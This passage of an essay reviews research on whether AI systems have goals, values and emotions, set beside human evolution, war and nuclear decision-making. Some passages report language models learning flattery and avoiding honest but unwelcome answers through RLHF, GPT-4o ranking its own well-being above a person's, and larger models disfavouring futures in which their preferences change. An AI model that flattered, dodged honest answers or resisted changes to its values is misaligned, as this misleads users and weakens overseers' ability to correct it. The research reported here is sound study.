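Researchers can also build agents that find their own goals, for example by giving them an intrinsic reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as a reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. An agent might be rewarded, for instance, for reaching places it has not seen before. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes simulated fruit flies that learned without any outside reward, using 20 forms of motivation that researchers built in, whereas real flies' motivation evolved. One form, which rewards an agent for developing clearly different kinds of behavior, closely matched how exploration varies among individual flies.

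With language models, an instruction can replace an intrinsic reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score or task. A program prompted each agent to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the program reset the island and the conversation, leaving the agent only the files it had written.

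The agents built towers, climbed hills and tested how far they could throw things. One spelled its name in cubes, set up ten blocks as bowling pins, and threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart in memory of the ring. Another surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground. The agents started from the same position, but their histories differed, and one never stepped onto a raised platform.

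After their time on the island, the agents generally did better than newcomers on four measurable tasks that Cloos and colleagues gave them, such as building the tallest possible tower. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse at the task that needed it. The agents had learned useful skills before they were given the tasks, like the simulated animal that practiced opening boxes before the boxes held any food.

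Nobody had told the agents to bowl, but the main runs included a file that described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, so bowling may have served an aim that people had assigned. A child's game may likewise serve a curiosity that the child never chose. It is harder to tell whether the agents were pursuing goals or writing the kind of story that people write about castaways, since bowling and memorials both come from human culture.

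In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) saw that influence more plainly in a much smaller model. When they let it choose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a prime-number checker, all common exercises in training data. It often repeated tasks because it hadn't recorded them, and it explored its surroundings only if its instructions encouraged this. The agents on the island had a stronger model, a richer world and better memory, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these explains the difference in behavior.

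### Preferences from human ratings

RLHF could produce preferences that nobody intended, because raters reward qualities they don't mean to reward. If they choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60 percent of the time, and training pushes hard toward high ratings, their mild preference for flattery can make the model flatter consistently. RLHF might also explain the restraint that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed in some of Payne's simulated crises.

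Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for such habits in 20 language models. They made each model begin the task it had chosen, rather than only asking what it preferred. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The difference in scores corresponds to a model choosing an otherwise similar question without this drawback about 86 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that RLHF once led models to flatter people openly and now leads them to avoid awkward subjects.

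Other preferences are harder to trace to what developers reward. When offered a short and a long version of the same job, models picked the short one more often for dull work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers want models that will do dull work, so Wang and colleagues think the preference emerged without anyone training for it. It may have come from human writing, which contains plenty of complaints about dull work. They could not compare the models with versions from before the later training, so they could not tell which stage produced which preference. They therefore have much better evidence that the preferences exist than that RLHF caused any of them.

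### Coherent rankings

Habits need to fit together before they amount to a set of values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 language models do. They asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders.

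They then tried to explain all the answers with one set of numbers. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 percent of the time. If no set of numbers fits the answers well, the model has no consistent ranking.

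Larger models made more consistent choices. One measure was how often they preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1 percent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

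Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny favoring one country's people over another's. But larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Rankings also became more alike as models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training data.

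A model that ranks outcomes consistently still may not act on that ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country, that the model had previously ranked either high or low. A panel of language models that could not see this promise preferred the work written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

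The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman stressed how important it was to perform well. Promises to fund harmful causes made the work worse. So the models responded to some consequences but not to their own rankings, and those rankings look more like survey answers than drives. This difference would matter in war, where much depends on how hard each side will work for what it prefers.

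### Fairness at the trading desk

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve study, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that a change of wording could make generous models selfish. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot punish a low offer, so a player who cares only about money should give nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, and the researchers estimated that most disliked unequal outcomes more than people typically do. When the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trade between a trader and an institutional buyer, offers moved toward zero, and the two Llama 4 models' offers fell all the way to zero.

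The amount offered also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1 percent when advising the first player, but about 44 percent when the prompt told it to be that player. Some models recognized the game and cited research on what people usually offer, so they may have been reporting a known result rather than showing a preference.

Cook and colleagues state that language models "don't actually want anything" because they are not sentient. Their experiment can't establish this, since it measures choices, not feelings. The effect of the new wording also doesn't show that the models have no values, because the wording changed the relationship between the players while keeping the arithmetic the same. A person who splits a restaurant bill evenly with a friend may bargain hard with a bank over currency the next morning, because being fair to a friend is different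 from being fair to a bank.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that a model's financial choices can change with irrelevant features of the list of options, which is hard to excuse. Anyone who delegates a decision to such a model is also letting preferences they may never have seen influence the result.

### Whether an outside source matters

Nasser's aims could be his own even though he never chose the drives behind them, so a machine's goals are not ruled out as its own just because they came from outside. This argument removes one reason for denying that machines have aims, but it does not show that they have any, since a thermostat's setting also comes from outside.

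Training has a designer and evolution does not, but having a designer does not seem to stop a goal from being an agent's own. Breeders deliberately produced sheepdogs that like to herd, and the urge still seems to be the dog's. The designer's intentions matter more for deciding whom to blame when the dog causes harm. A more important difference is that developers can keep changing a model after it has acquired its goals, while natural selection cannot alter the tastes of a living person.

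A defender of Payne could answer that human drives matter to people because their bodies can fail. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider evolution necessary but insufficient to explain agency, and turn to research on the origin of life for what is missing. This resembles Damasio and Di Paolo's view that caring starts with something that has to keep itself alive. But if a goal matters only to something whose body can fail, it no longer matters whether the goal evolved or was learned. The simulated agents that evolved their rewards would not qualify if a simulated death does not count, while a robot with a fragile body might qualify even if all its goals came from training.

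Persistence may also be required. A grudge can last for decades, but one sentence in a prompt may reverse a language model's preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity inside Google's Gemma-3-27B that tracked which tasks the model favored. By strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for another, they could move the model's chance of choosing a task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. In its ordinary role as an assistant, the pattern was stronger for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but this reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

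The characters shared some of this machinery for valuing things, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences common to all of them. That makes it difficult to say which preferences are the model's own. People also behave differently as soldiers and as parents, though a stranger usually can't switch them between those roles with a single sentence. But machines' goals are not always so impermanent, since the maze agents kept old goals through millions of steps of training on new ones.

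The most demanding requirement is the ability to revise one's aims. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can want to have different desires, as an addict may want to stop wanting a drug. Language models show at least some preferences about their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongly held preferences had reversed. This fits Omohundro's prediction that machines will protect their goals, but the models only ranked descriptions and did not resist any actual change.

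Models are less good at changing their priorities on request. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases and asked for both a diagnosis and the probability of disease. From the answers, they inferred how heavily each model weighted a missed illness relative to a false alarm. The models were fairly consistent, but they did poorly at describing the values that explained their decisions and at adopting different ones when told to.

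People are often bad at both of these things too. When someone gives up a grudge, it is usually for the sake of something else they want, such as a quiet life, and they did not choose that wish either. It is fair to expect a machine to revise one aim in light of its others, but humans would also fail a test that required them to do so from a standpoint nobody supplied.

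## Whether human strategy depends on evolved emotion

Even if a machine can learn goals without an evolutionary past, Payne may still be right about people. But his account of human strategy relies on two claims that researchers dispute: that fighting between prehistoric groups shaped the human mind, and that people need emotion to choose well.

### How common war was before farming

In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki describes one camp that thinks war is ancient and probably acted as a selective force, and another that thinks it is recent. Evidence from apes can't settle the disagreement, because chimpanzees kill members of neighboring groups, while bonobos, which are just as closely related to humans, apparently do not.

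Payne takes part of his argument about war and cooperation from the economist Samuel Bowles. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), Bowles estimated the share of adult deaths that came from attacks by other groups. He kept 15 estimates from archaeology and 8 from ethnography, and both sets average about 14 percent. The individual estimates vary widely. He put the share at 46 percent in one Nubian cemetery, 12,000 to 14,000 years old, and at 3 percent in another of the same age nearby.

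Deaths in war are hard to count from skeletons. Fewer than a third of the arrows in wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars had struck bone, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to someone who died in battle. On the other hand, archaeologists may be more eager to publish a cemetery full of arrowheads than one without any, and a broken skull doesn't show whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own. Bowles acknowledges all of these problems.

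The historian Azar Gat, in *War in Human Civilization* (2006), arrived at a similar figure of about 15 percent of adults and 25 percent of men. He relied heavily on Australia, a continent of foragers with no farmers or states until Europeans came. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objects, in *Pinker's List* (2013), that the archaeological cases in such tallies are unusually violent, so their average is a poor guide to prehistory. He finds few signs of war in many regions until people settled down, grew more numerous and developed hierarchies. But foragers seldom built fortifications, and they killed each other with their hunting weapons, so their wars would have left few signs.

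Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, listed the 148 killings recorded in the earliest good descriptions of 21 mobile forager societies, which they took from a standard sample of the world's cultures. More than half of the killings with clear information involved one killer and one victim, and the motives were often personal, such as rivalry over a woman, stolen honey or an insult. Disputes between groups led to 50 of the killings, or about 34 percent. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for 38 of those 50, and without the Tiwi the share falls to 15 percent. In 10 of the 21 societies, no recorded killing involved more than one killer.

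Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* describes the evidence for ancient war as "extraordinarily flimsy". That is too harsh, because Fry and Söderberg and Bowles measured different things. Suppose 100 adults in a society die over several decades, 20 of them by violence, and 7 of those 20 at the hands of another group. Fry and Söderberg would correctly report that 35 percent of killings were between groups, and Bowles would correctly report that war caused 7 percent of deaths. The Tiwi are the violent exception in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but Bowles attributes 10 percent of their deaths to war, which is below his average.

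Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, adds that their sample leaves out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal, and that every society in it lived under a state that was trying to suppress fighting. He also counts any killing of an outsider by a coalition as war, whatever the motive, and points out that urban gangs kill over personal grudges too. These are good reasons to think the sample understates ancient war. His further argument, that the unstable climate of the Ice Age drove strangers into one another's territory, is plausible but hard to check. Fry and Söderberg explain that mobile bands would make poor armies because they are small, their members have relatives in neighboring bands, and nobody has the authority to order anyone else to fight.

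### What selection through war could produce

Bowles wanted to know how much an altruistic trait could cost the person who had it and still spread, if groups with more altruists won more of their fights. His answer is

c* = 2kλ[F / (1 − F) + 1/n].

Here c* is the largest loss of expected offspring at which the trait can still spread. k is the chance that a group fights another to the finish in a given generation, and λ measures how much altruists improve a group's odds of winning. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of people in one generation of a group. Bowles sets k at twice the share of deaths due to war, because the average group loses half its fights.

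For the Tiwi, k is 0.2. With his values of 2 for λ, 0.04 for F and 26 for n, the formula gives 0.8 × (0.042 + 0.038), or about 0.064. A trait that reduced its bearer's expected offspring by 6 percent could therefore still have spread. For the Anbara, a more peaceful people in the same part of Australia, the limit is about 3 percent. Even a 3 percent reduction is substantial, because without competition between groups it would shrink the altruists from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in about 150 generations.

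In Bowles's model, war did not have to be common, or the main form of violence, to affect human evolution. The model's weak point is λ, which Bowles says nobody can estimate from evidence about hunter-gatherers. Setting it at 1 instead of 2 would halve every result. He also warns that the model shows only what effects war could have had.

Altruism toward one's own group is only part of the psychology that Payne describes. Fear is far older than war, since it helps any animal that has predators. Many primates compete for rank within their groups. Many of the killings that Fry and Söderberg list, which involve insults, sexual rivals and revenge, look like the result of wounded pride, and they happened in societies where Fry and Söderberg found little war. If Payne is wrong about prehistoric war, most of his account of fear and honor could still be right, but his claim that the threat of war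 made people form large, loyal coalitions would be harder to defend.

### Darwin and the realists

Scholars of international politics had a similar dispute around 2000. Realists hold that states compete for power and security. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr traced this competition to human sinfulness, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau to an innate lust for power. In *Bringing in Darwin*, published in *International Security* in 2000, Bradley Thayer offered a scientific explanation instead. He proposed that natural selection made people egoistic and inclined to dominate, because those who secured food, mates and rank left more descendants.

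Duncan Bell and Paul MacDonald replied in the same journal in 2001 with *Start the Evolution Without Us*. They thought the biology was much more contested than Thayer had suggested, and they objected to inferring the conduct of people and states from genes. A "selfish" gene, for example, need not make people selfish. It can spread by making a woman feed her sister's children, who are likely to carry it too.

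Bowles's later work makes Thayer's position harder to defend. Both start from competition, but Thayer derives egoism from it, while Bowles derives a willingness to die for one's group. People plainly show some of each, so knowing that humans evolved isn't enough to predict which one a government will display.

Realism may not need a theory of human nature. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist of the late twentieth century, argued that states compete because no higher authority protects them. Even a state of placid people would have to arm if its neighbors might attack. This resembles the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, and it has the same limitation, since it explains why states want security but not why a state would risk its security to get an apology.

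### Honor that people learn

Bowles modeled genes, but he writes that the model applies "with even greater force" to behavior that people pass on through culture, because groups differ more in their customs than in their genes. If F were 0.08 instead of 0.04, the limit for the Tiwi would rise from about 6 percent to 10 percent. A band that praised brave fighters and shamed cowards could have beaten its neighbors without differing from them genetically.

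There is good evidence that people learn at least part of their code of honor. In a 1996 study, Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues had a man bump into male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and call them an obscene name. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose 79 percent in insulted students from the American South, compared with 33 percent in insulted Northerners and 42 percent in Southerners who were not insulted. The researchers attributed the difference to the South's history of herding and weak law enforcement, which meant that a man who let an insult pass might soon have his animals stolen.

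Upbringing may also affect how governments fight. In *Honor and War* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared international disputes under American presidents from the South with those under other presidents. The disputes under Southerners were twice as likely to involve force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. There have been few Southern presidents, and they didn't take office at random, so other differences could be responsible. Richard Nixon, who grew up in California, seems to have dreaded humiliation in Vietnam just as much as Lyndon Johnson, a Texan, did.

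National honor also requires people to treat a country as something that others can insult. On The Scholar's Stage, Greer discusses the cognitive scientist Pascal Boyer's observation that people speak of groups as if they were single persons, as when they say an administration is "angry with China". Boyer thinks this comes naturally because people are using mental abilities that evolved for understanding individuals. Greer wonders whether people have a similar folk theory of strategy.

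If that is roughly right, honor combines an old bodily reaction with learned rules about what counts as an insult, who has suffered it and what he must do next. The rules can spread without the reaction. A boy can learn the etiquette of dueling from novels without ever being insulted, and anything else that learns from human writing could learn it the same way, though it would have no cortisol response to an insult. How much that matters depends on what the bodily reaction contributes to a decision.

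### Two bad decks and two good ones

Damasio argues that emotion contributes a great deal to human strategy. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They still did well on intelligence tests, but their emotions had become flat and they could no longer manage their lives. One patient, offered two dates for an appointment, spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. Damasio then suggested the second date, and the patient agreed.

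The same patient had recently driven to the laboratory on an icy road. A driver ahead of him braked in panic and skidded, but the patient calmly followed the correct procedure and drove on.

Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, such as with a racing heart or a tight stomach, and the ventromedial cortex helps link that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. In a similar situation, the reaction returns, or the brain simulates it, before the person has finished thinking. This reaction marks some options as bad and others as good, so only a few need careful thought. Without these markers, a patient can keep comparing two possible appointment days indefinitely.

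Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a task now called the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totaling $1,250 | −$250 |
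| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players try all four decks and gradually move to C and D. In the original 1994 study, patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

A second study, in 1997, measured how much players sweated, a sign of bodily arousal. Ten healthy players began to sweat when about to draw from a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Six patients never developed this warning response, and three of them still drew from the bad decks after working out which ones were bad. Damasio's team concluded that bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those signals.

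Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first conclusion in 2004. The earlier researchers had asked players broad questions about what they knew, while Maia and McClelland asked detailed ones, such as how good each deck was and how much it would pay on average. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, so conscious knowledge could explain their choices without an unconscious signal. Their sweating might have reflected what they already knew.

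This leaves the three patients who understood the game but played it badly. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested a different explanation in 2005. In the standard order of cards, decks A and B look best at first because their big penalties come later, so players have to abandon an early preference. Fellows and Farah moved the penalties nearer the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In the standard game, they may have had trouble giving up decks that had looked good at first.

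Results from other patients cast doubt on the body's role. In 2001 Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the task to people whose spinal injuries were high enough to cut off much of the feedback from the body, and these patients played normally. Damasio can answer that some signals still reach the brain by other routes, or that the brain simulates the missing ones. Either may be true, but a hypothesis that allows for normal play with or without signals from the body is hard to refute.

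Flat emotions can even be an advantage. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Damasio, gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. A win paid $2.50 and a loss paid nothing, so each bet gained 25 cents on average. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion took the bet about 84 percent of the time and finished with $25.70. Healthy players took it about 58 percent of the time, became more cautious after losing, and finished with $22.80. The patients probably bet more often because they were less averse to losses.

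Together, these studies show that emotion is closely involved in how healthy people choose, but not that it generally improves their choices. Emotion tends to help when a person must drop a bad habit or settle a trivial question, and to hurt when the right course is to keep accepting small, favorable risks, and war presents both kinds of problem.

### Fear, anger and belief

Different emotions also affect judgment in different ways, which is missed when they are all treated as interference with reasoning. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner compared two unpleasant emotions. In one problem, people chose between a program that would certainly save some people from an epidemic and one that gambled on saving everyone or no one. Fearful people tended to prefer the certain option, and angry people the gamble. Fearful people also gave more pessimistic estimates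 of the risks in their own lives, while angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people.

Lerner and Keltner explain this by the impressions of the world that come with each emotion. People feel fear when events seem uncertain and out of their control, and anger when they are sure who is to blame and think they can do something about it. Those impressions then carry over to matters unrelated to the original cause. The researchers found a similar pattern when they induced the emotions by asking people to write about things that frightened or angered them.

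After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and colleagues ran a related experiment with 973 Americans. Participants prompted to feel angry about the attacks expected less terrorism than those prompted to feel afraid. Both groups were living through the same events, so the difference came from the emotion and not from the evidence. A president surrounded by advisers might not shift as much as a person filling in a survey.

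Jonathan Mercer, a scholar of international relations, thinks even this picture separates emotion too sharply from thought. In *Emotional Beliefs* (2010), he argues that some beliefs partly consist of emotion. Trust is his clearest example. If A trusts B, A is more confident that B will behave well than the evidence supports, and A's warm feeling toward B supplies the extra confidence. Without that feeling, A would only be predicting what B will do. Mercer says the same about credibility, on which every threat depends. A government's threat is credible only if an opponent believes it, and that belief always goes beyond the available facts.

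In October 1950, during the Korean War, China warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would enter the war if American troops crossed into North Korea. Officials in Washington disliked and distrusted the ambassador and thought the warning was a bluff. The troops crossed, and within weeks Chinese forces attacked them. The episode fits Mercer's theory, because the officials' contempt for the ambassador seems to have been part of their belief that China was bluffing. But a calm analyst with a low opinion of the ambassador's record might have made the same mistake. It is hard to test whether a feeling is part of a belief or merely accompanies it, because nobody can observe the belief separately.

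Mercer's argument does support one part of Payne's case. A strategist has to predict how proud, frightened or trusting people will respond, so he needs to know how their feelings affect what they believe. He doesn't necessarily need to share those feelings, just as a con man can understand his victim's trust without sharing it.

### Deaths that people cannot feel

People often hope that fear will prevent a nuclear war, and it may have done so. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a Soviet attack destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Three months later he gave a conciliatory speech about relations with the Soviet Union. He already hated nuclear weapons and had other reasons to change his tone, so the film doesn't fully explain the speech, but it helped him picture the destruction of a particular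 town instead of a casualty figure.

Fear can also cause wars. Thucydides thought that Sparta fought because it feared the growth of Athenian power. Lerner and Keltner's fearful subjects preferred a sure thing, but a leader who expects a missile attack within the hour may not have one, and striking first may look safest.

Another difficulty is that feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of people at risk, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. One drowning child can upset people more than a report of 10,000 dead. Slovic (2023) describes human feelings as "innumerate". He thinks relying on them usually works but can cause serious mistakes when the consequences are large and unfamiliar, as they would be in a nuclear war.

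In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and colleagues surveyed 2,957 Americans about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could let the war continue or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, depending on the version they read. When the description didn't mention American deaths, about 14 percent chose the smaller strike and 15 percent the larger. When it predicted that continuing the war would kill 40,000 American soldiers, the figures were 50 percent and 36 percent.

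An unemotional person who valued Americans above Iranians would also support a strike more if it saved more soldiers, so this pattern is not irrational in itself. To justify killing 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers, such a person would have to value one American at more than 1,000 Iranians, or more than 20,000 if the strike killed 2 million. Yet more than 20 percent of respondents preferred the strike when only 100 soldiers were at risk, and the number of Iranian deaths made little difference until projected American deaths reached 8,000. Numbing could explain this, but so could a minority of respondents who gave no weight to enemy civilians' lives.

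A better test of numbing held the number of soldiers saved at 8,000. Fewer people supported a strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero. Someone who counted only lives would treat the two alike. As a rough illustration, if feeling grew with the square root of the number of deaths, the first reduction would feel about a third as large as the second.

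The researchers then offered everyone the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Many called the smaller strike better by comparison, and one described it as "kind of like a bargain". Some of this rise reflects consistent preferences, because a person can prefer the smaller strike to the ground war and the ground war to the larger strike. But among those who had first seen the smaller strike, total support with all three options available was only 32.2 percent. The gap of about 8 points suggests that the order in which an adviser presents options could affect whether a president uses the bomb.

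Anger and protectiveness seem to have made people more likely to favor a strike. Respondents with the most punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as the least punitive respondents. Women favored strikes more than men whenever the survey gave a number of American deaths, and less when it gave no number. According to Scientific American, women in the survey said they felt more protective of the troops, so concern for one group can make it easier to accept the deaths of another.

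Even so, about 70 percent of all choices were for continuing the ground war, and many respondents cited moral horror at killing civilians or dread of a wider nuclear war as their reason. Emotion led some people to reject the bomb however many soldiers the ground war would kill, and it led others to lose track of how many civilians the bomb would kill. A planner that counted deaths perfectly would avoid that error, but it might also lack the restraint of those who rejected the bomb. If told to value one American as much as three Iranians, it would not hesitate to accept 100,000 civilian deaths to save 40,000 soldiers.

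Unlike survey respondents, heads of government have advisers, briefings and more to lose. But McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, warns that many leaders of new nuclear powers run highly personal regimes, in which few institutions check their judgment. She lists four biases that affect such leaders, including overconfidence and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and what it will cost. A person can have either bias while calm. Relying on leaders to stay calm is therefore a weak safeguard, and *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* calls instead for better decision procedures and clearer assessments of consequences.

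*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, applies this psychology to leaders who use AI. Slovic and Lin argue that current systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. On this account, AI could contribute to a war without having fear, pride or aims of its own. For example, a president who received a hundred accurate casualty estimates an hour from an AI system might become more numb to the deaths than if he had seen a single photograph.

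### Choosing without emotion

The Iowa gambling task shows that a choice can require very little emotion. A spreadsheet that recorded the average result for each deck would show, after ten cards from each, that A and B lose $25 a card and that C and D gain $25. It could then select C or D every time, without a body or a sweat response. It could also choose between the two appointment dates if its designer programmed it to take the first acceptable one.

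The spreadsheet still needs someone to specify that dollars count. In people, emotion plays much of that role by making some outcomes matter. It also draws attention to those outcomes and brings deliberation to an end. Damasio's patients show what happens when a brain that evolved to rely on emotion loses part of it, but they don't show whether a system that never had emotion needs it. Such a system might manage without emotion, though it would still need something to make it pursue some outcomes over others.

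In 1967, long before Damasio's experiments, the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that a creature with several goals and limited time can't keep reviewing all of them. It needs a mechanism that interrupts what it is doing when something urgent happens. A rabbit, for example, has to stop eating when a fox approaches. Simon thought emotion served this purpose in people, and he saw no reason why a machine could not have such a mechanism too.

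The evidence therefore supports Payne's claim that human strategists depend on emotion, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that any strategist must, if that is what he means. Choice requires some way of ranking outcomes, noticing what is urgent and deciding when to stop thinking. Evolution gave humans emotions that do all three, often well and sometimes disastrously. If emotion includes any mechanism that does these things, even an unfelt one, then perhaps every capable strategist needs emotion, but it doesn't have to have evolved. If emotion has to be felt, nothing in the gambling task, the experiments on fear and anger or the nuclear surveys shows that choosing requires it.

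## Whether language models take on emotion and bias from human text

In 2018 Payne expected AI to lack the loss aversion that makes people fight hard for what they already hold. Seven years later he tested whether language models had picked up human attitudes to gains and losses from human writing.

### One gamble in seven settings

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. He ran Claude with and without extended reasoning and counted it as two models. Each scenario offered three options. The safe one gave a certain half point, the middle one a 50 percent chance of one point, and the boldest a 25 percent chance of two. All three are worth half a point on average, so someone who cares only about averages has no reason to prefer any of them.

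One version of each scenario presented the points as something to gain, and the other presented them as a way to prevent or reverse a loss. Prospect theory predicts more gambling in the loss version. Payne scored the safe choice as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2, and he ran each version 25 times per model. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so a positive number fits the theory.

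| Scenario | Safe choices, loss version | Safe choices, gain version | Framing effect (average of five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 8% | 89% | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | 24% | 55% | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | 25% | 40% | +0.19 |
| Business merger | 66% | 62% | −0.03 |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% | −0.04 |
| Career change | 87% | 42% | −0.51 |

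The effect was statistically significant for all five models in the championship, four in the English border dispute and three in the maritime crisis. It was also significant for all five in the career scenario, but in the opposite direction. Models usually took the guaranteed job when their industry was in decline, and more often took a risk when the scenario described opportunity.

Payne states in his summary that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but his figures support this only when the military scenarios are compared with the merger. The effect in the championship scenario was about four times as large as in the border dispute. The effect in the career scenario was also larger than in the border dispute, though in the opposite direction.

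The championship result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the two versions describe different games. In the gain version the score is tied with two minutes left, so even a guaranteed half-point lead could win the title. In the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who plays safe when tied and attacks when far behind is being sensible. However, none of the options could make up 15 points, and GPT-4o still defended the all-out attack as the only realistic way back into the game. It seems to have followed what people usually say about trailing teams more closely than the numbers it was given.

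The military scenarios have a milder form of the same problem. In the loss version, a rival has occupied territory belonging to the model's country, while in the gain version the crisis is a chance to expand. People generally think it more legitimate to defend territory than to seize it, and o3 once justified a military response partly as lawful self-defense. The models may therefore have responded to their country's right to the territory as well as to the threat of loss. Either way, they took more risks as defenders than as attackers, a human pattern Payne had expected machines to lack.

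In the three English-language military scenarios, including the trade dispute, the models chose the boldest option only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne thinks the language of diplomacy prompts them to act like responsible statesmen. But models showed no nuclear taboo in his later crisis simulations, which suggests that this restraint has limits. The restraint also depended on the language, with the border dispute producing 12 escalations in French and none in English.

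### Payne's appeal to language games

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 equivalent choices in mathematical notation. The models called the options equal in 396 of 400 answers, whether the notation described gains or losses. When he required them to pick one, they always took the certain option. He concludes that the bias comes from the language of a scenario, since the same models reason well without it.

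This goes a little too far. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, o3 assumed that value rises in a straight line with the number of points. According to prospect theory, the line bends for people, and the bend makes them gamble over losses. A model that assumes a straight line has to value the three options equally. The test shows that the models can do the arithmetic, but it gave them little opportunity to show a bias.

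Payne interprets the results through the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work compared using language to playing games. A word gets its meaning from the activity in which people use it, so "attack" means one thing to a football coach and another to a foreign minister. On Payne's reading, the ways people talk about sport, careers and war contain their habits of judgment. A model that learns to talk about these subjects also learns the habits, and a scenario's wording determines which ones it applies.

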